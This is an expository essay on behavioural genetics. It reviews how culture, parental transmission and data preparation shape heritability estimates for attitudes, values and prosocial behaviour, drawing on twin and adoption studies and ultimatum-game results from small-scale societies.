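*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 29 commentaries on the article. Waring, Wood and Xue, in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, object that Uchiyama and colleagues seem to assume that culture mostly makes the members of a group more alike. Societies also divide labour, and people who learn to be priests, soldiers or nurses learn different things. Waring and colleagues therefore give culture its own term and write heritability as

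V_G / (V_G + V_c + V_e)

where the three terms are the genetic, cultural and environmental variances. Medicine is their example. It reduces the effect of disease, and with it the importance of immunity genes, but makes people's health depend on the health system they belong to. If V_G drops from 0.4 to 0.2, V_e from 0.5 to 0.2, and V_c rises from 0.1 to 0.3, heritability falls from 40% to 29%.

They also suggest that culture has been lowering heritability over the long run of human evolution. By the breeder's equation, a trait with half the heritability responds half as much to the same selection, so genetic evolution would slow as cultural evolution took over. Their evidence is the growth of practices such as food production, medicine and collective defence. They have no series of heritability estimates over that period, and nobody could have collected one.

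Uchiyama and colleagues had allowed for part of this objection. They wrote that for traits where culture masks genes, heritability could be lower in uniform societies than in diverse ones, if the masking outweighed the loss of environmental variance. Researchers still dispute which effect is usually larger. They could make progress by reporting the variances as well as their ratio, since the ratio alone cannot show whether V_G shrank or V_c grew.

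Burt (2022), in *Cultural evolutionary theory is not enough*, is more critical. She calls the model underdeveloped and its concept of culture ambiguous, and thinks it neglects social structure. This last point matters for the American IQ figures, because poor families might live in more varied conditions as a result of how governments fund schools and where landlords will rent to them. Calling the result "cultural clustering" could obscure those causes. Her complaint about ambiguity also applies to the formula, since V_c could include things as different as table manners and hospital budgets.

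Other commentators think heritability itself is the problem. Shuker and Dickins (2022), in *Measuring heritability*, argue that estimates that generalise across contexts are never a plausible aim. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, stress that heritability is only a correlational value, and *The dubious precision and utility of heritability estimates* (2022) concludes that science should stop using it. Uchiyama and colleagues agree that no trait has a single heritability, but they still want to predict how the estimates will vary. The critics who reject the measure altogether leave, if anything, even less room for using it to measure culture's share of values.

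### When people react to a genetic difference

Culture can also create genetic variance. In Jencks's example of a society that mistreats red-haired children, hair colour affects IQ only because of the mistreatment. If 4% of the children had red hair and the mistreatment lowered each of their IQs by 15 points, it would add about 9 points to a variance of 225. Identical twins always match on hair colour, so this variance counts as genetic. It would disappear if people stopped mistreating the children, even though no genes had changed. A custom that singles out half the population can add far more genetic variance, as in Block's example of a society where only women wear earrings.

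The same could happen with values. Suppose officials in some country treat tall people with more respect, tall people therefore trust the authorities more, and this effect accounts for 10% of the variance in trust. Height has a heritability of about 0.8, so a twin study would attribute 8% of the variance in trust to genes. A researcher with DNA data would find that genetic variants for height predict trust in the authorities. The calculation would be correct, but the 8% would disappear if officials stopped treating tall people with more respect.

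*Differential application of cultural practices at the family and individual levels* (2022) points out that families may apply a practice differently according to a child's genetic make-up. For example, parents may drill patience into an impulsive child and leave a placid one alone. This masks a genetic difference, and how much the parents do depends on the difference itself, so the genetic and cultural influences can't be separated even in principle.

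### Values copied from parents

Parents pass on both genes and opinions to their children, which can make learned values look genetic. The geneticists Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled this problem in 1973. According to Lala and Feldman, these first models showed that cultural transmission from parent to child could make a trait appear highly heritable even if none of the transmission was genetic.

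In a simplified example, parents in one population influence a value only through genes, and the value's heritability is 0.4. A child gets half of each parent's genes, so parent and child correlate at 0.2. In a second population, genes have no effect on the value, but each child takes on a fifth of each parent's distance from the population mean, so parent and child again correlate at 0.2. A researcher who estimates heritability by doubling that correlation gets 0.4 in both populations.

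Comparing siblings doesn't necessarily distinguish the two populations. In the first, siblings correlate at 0.2. In the second, copying from the same two parents gives them a correlation of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. But if other things about the home, such as the neighbourhood, add 0.12, the total is also 0.2.

| Relatives | Genes only | Copying and home only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent and child | 0.20 | 0.20 |
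| Siblings or fraternal twins | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Identical twins | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Adoptive parent and child | 0 | 0.20 |

With data on ordinary families alone, a researcher has two correlations and three unknowns (genes, copying and the rest of the home), so many combinations fit equally well. Data on identical twins and adopted children help separate them, because combinations that predict the same correlations in ordinary families can predict different ones for twins and adoptees. This ambiguity is therefore a stronger objection to estimates from parents and children than to the classical twin design.

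Twin data alone still cannot isolate the effect of copying. When genes and copying both operate, parents who are genetically disposed to a value also teach it more, so children who inherit the disposition also tend to be taught the value. In this simple model, that correlation makes identical and fraternal twins more alike by the same amount, so the formulas count it in C, along with the direct effect of copying and everything else about the home that twins share.

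Lala and Feldman report that twin estimates, too, can be far from the true heritability when parents transmit culture. The simplified version doesn't produce this error, so it must come from complications that version leaves out. One possibility is that children differ genetically in how readily they copy their parents, which the formulas would count as A. For IQ, they report that models with parent-to-child transmission reduce the estimated heritability from between 0.5 and 0.8 to between 0.29 and 0.42. Both ranges rest on assumptions, and the lower one depends on how the modeller represents the transmission.

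### Why DNA gives a lower figure

Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA, without comparing twins. They measure millions of single-letter differences in the genomes of many people and calculate how much of a trait's variance these differences together account for. The resulting estimates are usually lower than those from relatives, and geneticists call the gap "missing heritability".

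One explanation is that the DNA figure is too low because the usual DNA tests miss rare variants. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein and colleagues, 2025) supports this for many traits. It used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a British health database, to examine 34 traits and diseases. On average, DNA accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants supplying 68% and rare ones 20%. Those relatives were not specifically twins, however, and twin estimates are often higher, so the study leaves the gap between its estimates from relatives and twin estimates unexplained.

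Lala and Feldman instead doubt the family estimates, and think much of the missing heritability might disappear if models included what parents pass on besides genes. The effect of copying in the simplified version makes their explanation more convincing for estimates from parents and children than for those from twins. Twin estimates have other possible sources of error, such as special treatment of identical twins and effects that depend on combinations of genes.

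DNA-based estimates can also be too high. Parents' genes affect the home they provide, and children carry half of those genes, so a variant in a child may predict the child's schooling partly through its effect on the parents. A study of 1.1 million people of European ancestry produced a genetic score that accounted for 11 to 13% of the variance in educational attainment. The researchers warned that some of its predictive power came from the environment. Among African Americans, the same score accounted for only 1.6%.

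Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, and geneticists can use this randomness to remove most effects of the home from heritability estimates. Young and colleagues did this with Icelandic families in 2018 and estimated the heritability of educational attainment at 17%, with a standard error of about 9 points. Twin studies typically give about 40%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the 17% estimate is too imprecise for us to tell how much of the twin figure is wrong.

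For attitudes, the outcome matters less than one might expect. If the true additive genetic share of the variation in some attitude turned out to be 0.2 instead of 0.4, the other 0.2 might come from combinations of genes, the special treatment of identical twins, or differences between homes, and only some of that would be cultural.

### What a perfect estimate would leave out

Suppose geneticists overcame all these difficulties and knew everyone's full genome and the effect of every variant and combination of variants. Their heritability estimates for the wallet attitude would still leave out the 20 points that the strict society's rule adds to everyone's score, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the variance. In the society where the norm spread through schools, they would correctly report a heritability of 40% before the spread and 67% after.

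The list of variants they drew up would also depend on what the culture had already made uniform. Uchiyama and colleagues make this point about intelligence. Parasites lower IQ scores, so where infection is common, variants that protect against parasites should predict IQ. Once public health has controlled infection, those variants predict nothing, and the remaining ones act mostly in the brain and nervous system. Similarly, in a country where every child learns not to steal, a perfect genetic study of honesty might pick out variants that affect impulsiveness. Those would help explain why some people steal despite the lesson, but not how much the lesson reduces stealing among everyone else.

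## What twin and adoption studies of attitudes and values found

The first evidence that social attitudes are partly heritable dates from 1974. Since then, according to *Political Attitude and Fertility*, twin researchers have estimated the heritability of political attitudes at between 0.30 and 0.64, using various measures in different cultures. They usually attribute a smaller share of the variation to the shared environment, and sometimes none.

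### Conservatism

Many of these studies used versions of Wilson and Patterson's questionnaire, which lists short catch-phrases such as "Liberals" and "Living together". Respondents circle "Yes", "No" or a question mark for each. According to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015), Wilson and Patterson thought conservatism depended mainly on emotional reactions, and expected catch-phrases to trigger these better than full sentences would.

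In 1986, Martin and colleagues analysed Australian twins' answers to a fifty-item conservatism questionnaire and British answers to a forty-item one that measured radicalism. They also used a sample of spouses to find out how far people marry those who share their attitudes. Feldman and Ramachandran (2018) report in *Missing compared to what?* that genetic differences accounted for 56% of the variance in conservatism among Australian men and 69% among Australian women, and cultural transmission for none. Among British men, genetic differences accounted for 72% of the variance in radicalism and cultural transmission for none. Among British women, the figures were 24% and 12%. Martin and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that parents pass on attitudes other than through their genes.

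The estimated heritability of radicalism was three times as high for British men as for British women, and it is hard to think of a reason why. In Australia the estimate was higher for women, while in a later study of twins and their relatives in Virginia it was higher for men, at 0.65 against 0.45. Because the sex difference changes direction between samples, it is probably due largely to chance and to differences between questionnaires. No single estimate in this literature therefore deserves much weight.

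Averages over many samples are more reliable. Hatemi and colleagues (2014) combined twin data on 19 measures of ideology from five democracies. According to Schwabe and colleagues, the weighted averages were 0.40 for genes, 0.18 for the shared environment and 0.42 for the non-shared environment. Hatemi and colleagues also searched the genome for individual variants associated with ideology, but none passed the usual statistical threshold. This does not necessarily contradict the twin estimates, because each variant typically accounts for a very small part of the variation in behaviour, so detecting one takes an enormous sample.

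We also learn little about conservatism in particular from a heritability of 0.40. Feldman and Ramachandran quote a review by Turkheimer and colleagues of the history of such estimates for personality. Turkheimer and colleagues complain that the results replicate reliably but don't distinguish one kind of behaviour from another. Extraversion, introversion and many other traits are all about 0.4 heritable in most circumstances.

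### Attitudes that run in families for other reasons

Parents and children have similar opinions, but that alone doesn't show why. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* describes a survey of 1,905 students at an Australian university and 4,000 of their relatives and friends. Its results fit both cultural transmission and biological inheritance. Researchers can learn more from data on twins together with their parents and other siblings, which let them estimate what parents pass on apart from their genes and how alike the parents were to begin with.

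Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, used such a design with 1,440 German families, whose twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, convention and collective security. One item reads, "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. Earlier twin studies had attributed 30 to 50% of the variation in authoritarianism to genes and 10 to 30% to the shared environment. For dominance, the estimates were about 30% for genes and about 10% for the shared environment.

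In the German families, total genetic variance was about the same for authoritarianism and social dominance, but the home mattered more for authoritarianism. Parents passed authoritarianism on by non-genetic means as well as through their genes. A further 17% of its variance, after correction for measurement error, came from a correlation between genes and home, and so can't be assigned to either alone. Parents who were genetically disposed to authoritarianism also provided homes that encouraged it. For social dominance, Kandler and colleagues found no significant non-genetic transmission from parents and no significant correlation between genes and home. They suggest that authoritarianism concerns order within a group, which a family has to settle every day, while dominance concerns relations between groups, which come up mostly outside the home.

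The researchers had predicted that genes would matter more in the older twins and the home less, but neither prediction held. For authoritarianism, the influence that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings grew with age, from negligible at 15 to significant among the adults. Perhaps twins talk more about politics once they can vote, or perhaps they have the same friends. Each attitude was measured with only four items, which were not very closely correlated, so these details may not hold up with a longer questionnaire.

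Twins who influence each other can also distort the genetic estimate. If identical twins copy each other more than fraternal twins do, the formulas count the extra similarity as genetic. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, found signs of this in the earnings of American twins. The part of pay that depends on which firm a person works for looked substantially heritable, but its heritability fell substantially when they left out pairs who worked at the same firm. The same bias could affect twin studies of attitudes, since twins can pick up attitudes from each other at least as easily as jobs.

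Parents with similar attitudes can cause an error in the opposite direction. In an earlier German study, after correction for measurement error, identical twins correlated at 0.88 on authoritarianism and fraternal twins at 0.60. The simple formulas would give a shared environment of 32%. But the twins' mothers and fathers correlated at 0.45, so the fraternal twins probably shared more than half of the relevant genetic variation. When the researchers allowed for this, the shared-environment estimate shrank, and most of the remainder came from the twins' own generation.

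Some attitudes show a larger effect of the home than of genes. Faßbender, Wiebe and Bates (2019), in *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, studied generativity, the desire to leave something good to later generations, in a nationally representative sample of 756 twin pairs. By their figures, genes account for about 9% of the variance, the shared environment for 17% and everything else for 74%. The genetic estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

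| Attitude and sample | Genetic share | Shared environment or cultural transmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatism, Australian men | 0.56 | 0 |
| Conservatism, Australian women | 0.69 | 0 |
| Radicalism, British men | 0.72 | 0 |
| Radicalism, British women | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Ideology, average for five democracies | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Authoritarianism, earlier studies | 0.30–0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |
| Social dominance, earlier studies | about 0.30 | about 0.10 |
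| Concern for later generations | 0.09 | 0.17 |

### Values

Psychologists usually distinguish values from attitudes by their breadth. An attitude concerns a particular thing, such as the death penalty, while a value is a general goal, such as safety or independence, that guides many decisions. Most twin studies of values use Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence, or concern for the welfare of others (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism, the tenth value, falls between openness and self-enhancement. According to *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025), researchers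 have confirmed that the scheme is useful in over 500 samples from almost 100 countries.

In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all published twin studies of values. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared environment generally had a weaker effect, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

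Three studies of children are especially relevant, because parents should have the most influence in childhood. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath, 2011), 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 read short descriptions of people and rated how much each person was like them. Heritability was 0.34 for the conservation-to-openness dimension and 0.49 for the self-transcendence-to-self-enhancement dimension. The non-shared environment, including measurement error, accounted for the rest of the variation.

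Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of Jewish Israeli seven-year-olds. Each child sorted twenty cartoons of a character in activities such as helping others by how important the activity was. Heritability was 47% for self-enhancement, 31% for conservation and 29% for self-transcendence, and the shared environment accounted for none of the variation in these three values. For openness to change, genes accounted for none of the variation, the shared environment for 19% and other factors for 81%.

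In the Israeli study, children from religious families valued conservation more than children from non-religious families did. Both twins in a pair have the same family, so unless this difference was genetic, it belongs in the shared environment, which the twin model put at zero. If the two groups of children, which were of similar size, differed by half a standard deviation, that would account for only about 6% of the variance, and 174 pairs are too few to distinguish 6% from zero. Uzefovsky and colleagues found that a model without a shared environment fitted as well as one with it, so they kept the simpler model, as is common practice. An estimate of zero in such a study often means that the effect was too small for the sample to detect.

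*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) is the most informative of the three because parents took part too. In Germany, 399 twin pairs aged 7 to 11, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers rated portraits on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The table gives the children's average rating of each value, for one twin of each pair, next to the shares of variance. The shares for benevolence, power and self-direction add up to slightly less than 1 because a few hundredths came from the correlation between parents' genes and the homes they provided.

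| Value | Average rating | Genetic | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonism | 4.78 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Benevolence | 4.75 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Stimulation | 4.37 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Security | 4.26 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Self-direction | 4.09 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Conformity | 4.04 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Achievement | 3.30 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
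| Power | 2.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

On average, genes accounted for 26% of the variance and non-genetic transmission from parents for 1%. Correcting for measurement error raised the genetic share to 37% and left the share from non-genetic transmission at 1%. Kandler and colleagues concluded that parents and children have similar priorities mainly because they share genes.

The average ratings play no part in those calculations. The children rated benevolence 2.4 points above power, about twice the standard deviation of either value, and their parents also put benevolence far ahead of power. Kandler and colleagues point out that socialisation may shape these averages. Parents may teach children that some values matter more than others, especially those a society needs to function, and then nearly everyone will rank them high. Benevolence has one of the highest heritabilities in the table,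 at 40%, but that figure concerns only why some children rate it at 4 and others at 5 or 6. The ratings alone don't show why so few children put power first, since humans might also have evolved to prefer kindness to bossiness.

### Which faith, and how much faith

Twin researchers get different results for which religion a person belongs to than for how religious that person is. Byrnes cites a 1990 study by Eaves and colleagues in which the shared environment strongly affected religious affiliation. People raised Catholic or Muslim usually remain so as adults, at least in name, just as they usually keep their native language.

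As people grow up, genes account for more of the variation in how much religion matters to them. In a study that followed the same young people over time, which Uzefovsky and colleagues cite, the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood. The shared environment's contribution fell from 44% to 37%, still far more than for most values.

Identical twins might grow up apart, one in a Catholic family and one in a Lutheran family. If both become devout, or both stop attending church, the similarity in the strength of their faith will count as genetic. The difference in denomination will count as an effect of the home. Politics shows a similar contrast. Byrnes cites research by Hatemi and McDermott (2012) that found a strong shared-environment effect on party identification in the United States, but not on people's general position from liberal to conservative.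 Americans tend to pick up a party from the people around them in childhood, and each party includes people of many temperaments.

Even where religious observance is heritable, people learn the rules they observe from others. In observant Jewish families, children say a prayer before every meal, do not turn on lights on the Sabbath, and wait several hours after eating meat before eating dairy. Genes may affect how faithfully an adult keeps these rules, but no genotype would lead a child to wait between meat and dairy if nobody had taught them to.

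### What researchers remove before they compare twins

Twin researchers want to explain differences, so they prepare their data in ways that make differences easier to measure. Three common steps in this preparation discard something people share before anyone calculates a variance.

Psychologists build attitude scales from questions on which people disagree. Wilson and Patterson began with more than 130 catch-phrases that they thought would separate conservatives from others, and kept 50 after three rounds of analysis. The variance of a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion who say yes. It is 0.25 if half the respondents say yes, but only about 0.01 if 99% do, which makes the question almost useless for ranking people. A later version of the scale had phrases such as "Death Penalty", "Censorship" and "School Prayer". A phrase like "Looking after your children" would not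 have been selected. The heritability of a scale score is therefore the heritability of disagreements that psychologists picked out in a particular country and period.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath centred each person's scores on that person's own average, because some people use the top of a scale more freely than others do, and a twin study of raw ratings would partly measure that habit. If one child rates benevolence 6 and power 4, with an average of 5 across all the questions, and another rates them 4 and 2, with an average of 3, both score +1 on benevolence and −1 on power after centring. But if a culture led everyone to take all these values more seriously, centring would remove the change. It would also remove real differences between earnest families and easy-going ones, which might otherwise have counted as shared environment.

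The Israeli children's task did the same thing by design. Each child had to place two cartoons in the top category, two in the bottom, four in each category next to those, and eight in the middle. Every child's ratings therefore averaged exactly 3, and no child could rate everything as important or everything as unimportant.

**They correct scores for age.** Twins are the same age, so if opinions vary with age, their shared age makes both identical and fraternal pairs more alike, and the formulas count that added similarity as shared environment. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath therefore removed the average effects of age and sex from the scores before fitting their model. In their sample, children rated hedonism about 1.2 points higher than their mothers did, and the correction removed that gap from the analysis.

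Differences between age groups come partly from growing older and partly from growing up at a different time. Gvirtz and colleagues reported age differences at every level of Schwartz's scheme of values among 80,814 people aged 18 to 75, but they surveyed each person only once, so they could not fully separate ageing from generation. The age correction removes both. Suppose a twin sample has equal numbers from two generations, and opinion on some question has shifted by one standard deviation between them. The shift adds 0.25 to a variance of 1, so without the correction, 20% of the total variance would be attributed to shared environment. With the correction, that share would be zero, so the published estimates could completely miss a cultural change large enough to transform public opinion.

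A psychologist who wants to know why one person is more conservative than another has good reason to take all three steps. They become a problem only when somebody uses the results to judge how much people learn from their culture, because the steps discard evidence of that learning.

### What adoption changes

Adoption studies have an advantage over twin studies because they don't depend on fraternal twins sharing exactly half of the relevant genetic variation. Their findings on attitudes agree with those of twin studies. In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, identical and fraternal twins who had grown up in different homes completed a 28-item version of the conservatism scale, and the estimated heritability was 0.56. Australian identical twins who grew up together correlated at 0.60 (men) and 0.64 (women) on a similar scale. The samples and questionnaires differ, so the comparison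 is only rough, but it suggests that sharing a home adds little to the similarity between identical twins.

But adoption within one country changes only the household. A baby adopted from a family in Hamburg into one in Munich will still speak German, go to a German school, live under German law, and hear much the same news and music. In the hypothetical strict society, where everyone learns a severe rule about lost property, an adopted child would gain the same 20 points in either home. The adoption study would detect only differences between households.

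The conservatism scale depends on this common background. One of its 28 phrases is "Busing", the American policy of taking children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix black and white pupils. Identical twins who had never met might well agree about it because they had similar temperaments, but only if both knew what busing was. Schwabe and colleagues suspect that some respondents didn't.

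Adoptive homes may also differ less from one another than homes in general, because agencies screen the parents. If homes account for 10% of the variance in an attitude among all families, but adoptive homes vary only half as much (in standard deviations), they will account for about 3% of the variance among adopted children. Byrnes notes that adoption studies tend to stay within one social class and one country, and that adoption has larger effects in studies that do not.

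### The case against parents instilling values

A small C is still evidence against the view that parents mould their children's values. Parents within one country hold different values, and many try hard to pass them on. If they succeeded as they do with language, siblings would have nearly the same values whatever their genes, and C would be close to 1. For most attitudes and values, it is below 0.2. The estimate of 1% for German parents counts especially strongly against this view because the children were between 7 and 11 and still living at home.

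Byrnes takes this evidence to support a rule of thumb that what parents do has little or no effect on their children's personality, intelligence or mental health as adults. He extends the rule to teachers who offer advice and officials who set playground budgets. He thinks people who find the rule hard to believe wrongly picture adults shaping passive children. In his view, children decide for themselves whom to admire and copy. As they grow up, they tend to admire slightly older children more and their parents less, perhaps least of all in puberty.

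He adds an evolutionary argument that goes back to the biologist Robert Trivers. The interests of parents and children overlap but are not the same. In rural Turkey, for example, parents valued obedience most in their children (60%) and independence least (18%). A child who simply absorbed whatever served the parents would be at a disadvantage, so natural selection should have made children hard to indoctrinate.

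It is also hard to attribute the influence of upbringing to E. Siblings could differ because their parents treat them differently, or because they have different teachers and friends. But Byrnes cites a review by Turkheimer and Waldron (2000) of such measurable differences between siblings, including parenting, peers, teachers and birth order. None had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. Turkheimer has called this the "gloomy prospect" for researchers who hoped to explain why people differ.

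All this counts against parents as the main source of the differences between people's values. It counts much less against culture, because Byrnes's alternative is itself a theory of how culture spreads. He thinks most children come to internalise cultural norms by copying admired friends, older children and celebrities. He gives the example of breastfeeding, which most American women gave up within a single generation in the mid-twentieth century, although their ancestors had practised it since long before there were humans. Attitudes to gay people have also changed quickly. Such changes would be hard to explain if children faithfully reproduced their parents' views. If children instead copy the people they respect, a new norm can reach most families at about the same time, and then it adds little to C.

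Byrnes lists several exceptions to his rule. Parents have more influence on outcomes that people settle early and rarely revisit, such as religious affiliation, political party and regional accent, although he thinks accent, and perhaps party, come more from local friends than from parents directly. Parents also affect whether their children go to college, because most people decide while still living at home. They can make unusual options familiar. Few Americans would think of living in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, but a child who grew up there might go back. The same applies to an obscure hobby or career, and perhaps to an unusual moral cause.

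Surveys of adult traits miss some effects of upbringing. A happy childhood is good in itself, and good advice can spare someone years of trial and error. An effect can also be worthwhile when it is small compared with the differences between people. If C is 4%, a home one standard deviation better than average raises the child's score by 0.2 standard deviations, since 0.2² = 0.04. That wouldn't change anyone's character, but parents might reasonably think it worth some effort.

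For culture, the most important limit of Byrnes's rule is that it covers only practices that some ordinary families follow and others do not. It does not cover extreme neglect or poverty, which these studies mostly leave out, and it cannot predict the effect of a new technology or cultural trend. It also does not cover anything that nearly all parents do, which Byrnes says could have a large effect on children while C stayed near zero.

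Parents may agree more about what to teach than about what to value themselves. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath cite a study by Benish-Weisman, Levy and Knafo (2013), who found that parents distinguish between their own values and the values they want their adolescent children to have. A mother who cares a lot about success and another who cares little may both tell their children to be kind and not to hit people. Researchers comparing the mothers' values with the children's would find no transmission, even if every child had learned what they were taught.

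## Prosocial behaviour measured among twins and across societies

Prosociality is the tendency to help, share, trust and cooperate. Attitude questionnaires are hard to use across societies, since a phrase like "Busing" means little outside one country and period. Researchers who study prosociality can instead use simple games in which people divide real money. Swedish twins, Tanzanian foragers and gardeners in the Peruvian Amazon have all played the ultimatum game. So for this one behaviour, we have both a heritability estimate within a country and an average for each of many societies.

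### The games

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) gets a sum of money and offers part of it to another (the responder). If the responder accepts, both keep their parts, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The players are anonymous and play once. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest possible amount. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) summarises how students actually play. Their most common offer is half, their average offer is between 40% and 45%, and responders refuse an offer of 20% about half the time.

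In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse the offer. Students then give 20 to 30% of the money on average, and the most common amount is zero. Proposers in the ultimatum game therefore probably offer some of their money to avoid a refusal.

In the trust game, one player (the investor) decides how much of a sum to send to another (the trustee). The experimenter usually triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10 coins and the trustee returns 15 of the resulting 30, both gain. A selfish trustee would return nothing, and an investor who foresaw this would send nothing. In practice, investors send a significant share on average, and most trustees return some money.

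In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of a sum to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half or doubles it, then divides it equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. In a group of four with doubling, players get back only half of each coin they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing. Students give 40 to 60% of the sum on average, though most give either everything or nothing.

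### What the twins did

In *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior* (2007), Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues studied 329 pairs of Swedish twins. Each person played both roles in the ultimatum game, according to National Geographic's *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play*. The smallest share that a twin would accept averaged about 33%. Genetic differences accounted for 42% of the variance in responders' behaviour, and the non-shared environment accounted for the remaining 58%. The estimate for the shared environment was zero, although the data were compatible with up to 21%.

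Reuter, Felten and colleagues (2013) note in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making* that the study detected no genetic influence on the offers the same twins made as proposers. An offer depends partly on a guess about what a stranger will refuse, and perhaps temperament affects that guess less than it affects a person's sense of being cheated.

Later twin studies of the ultimatum game gave similar figures for responders. *Born for fairness* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) combined the game with brain scans of young adults and estimated the heritability of refusing unfair offers at 24 to 35%. *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* (2024) estimated heritability at 41% for what twins regarded as fair at the start and 25% for how quickly that standard changed as new offers came in.

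*Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues, 2009) estimated that genetic differences explain about 20% of the variation in giving in the dictator game. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (2015), Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues asked twins how much they would contribute with and without knowing what others gave. Heritability was fairly low throughout, but higher when the twins knew that the others had given a lot. So even within one experiment, the estimate depended on how other people behaved, which a society's norms presumably affect.

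The evidence on trust is inconsistent. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic influence in a population-based twin sample of 1,012 people. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, by contrast, puts the broad-sense heritability of trust in people generally at 57%, of which 35 points are additive. Common DNA variants accounted for 7% of all the variation, about a fifth of the additive part. Earlier studies had found anything from almost nothing to 31%. All but one of them used questionnaires, each a different one, so the disagreement may come from the measures, the samples or the cultures.

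Discover's *Twins* summarises a study of South Korean twins aged 2 to 9. Genes accounted for 55% of the variance in prosocial behaviour and the non-shared environment for 45%, similar to the results in Western samples.

| Behaviour | Genetic share | Shared environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing ultimatum offers, Sweden | 0.42 | 0 (up to 0.21) |
| Making ultimatum offers, Sweden | none detected | – |
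| Starting standard of fairness | 0.41 (0.01 to 0.59) | 0 (up to 0.41) |
| Speed at which that standard changes | 0.25 (0 to 0.55) | 0.10 (0 to 0.46) |
| Giving in the dictator game | about 0.20 | – |
| Trust in people generally, adolescents | 0.57 (0.35 additive) | – |
| Prosocial behaviour, Korean children | 0.55 | 0 |

The ranges in brackets show the values compatible with the data, and they are very wide. For the starting standard of fairness, the genetic share could be anywhere from 1% to 59%. Small samples normally give wide ranges, because the genetic estimate is twice the gap between two uncertain correlations. With 60 pairs of each kind of twin and correlations of 0.35 and 0.175, the simple formulas give A = 0.35 with a standard error of 0.34. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take nearly 700 pairs of each kind.

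Twin researchers narrow the range by ruling out negative shares and, as in the study of Israeli seven-year-olds, by dropping the shared environment from the model. In the 2024 study, dropping it raised the lower limit for the starting standard from 1% to 18%. The extra precision came from assuming that the home has no effect, which the data could not confirm.

A single game is also a crude measure of generosity, which biases the heritability estimates downwards. *Genetic Architecture of Economic Preferences* (Cesarini, 2012) gives the example of risk aversion, where the correlation between identical twins rises to 0.70 after a correction for low reliability. If only half the variance in dictator gifts reflected stable differences between people, a genetic share of 20% of the total variance would be 40% of the stable part. Prosocial behaviour may therefore be more heritable within rich countries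 than most of these figures suggest.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Students behave similarly in these games across countries. Those in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta made much the same ultimatum offers. This could mean that the pattern is universal, or only that students everywhere live in similar conditions. In 1996, Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who grow their food in small forest clearings in Peru, behaved much less prosocially than students anywhere.

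A team of anthropologists and economists then ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers in 12 countries. In all, 564 pairs played the ultimatum game for stakes worth at least a day's local wages. The table shows nine of these societies.

| Society | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | Foraging and trade | 57% | – |
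| Aché (Paraguay) | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and gardening | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Gardening | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | Gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | Gardening | 25% | 0 of 14 |

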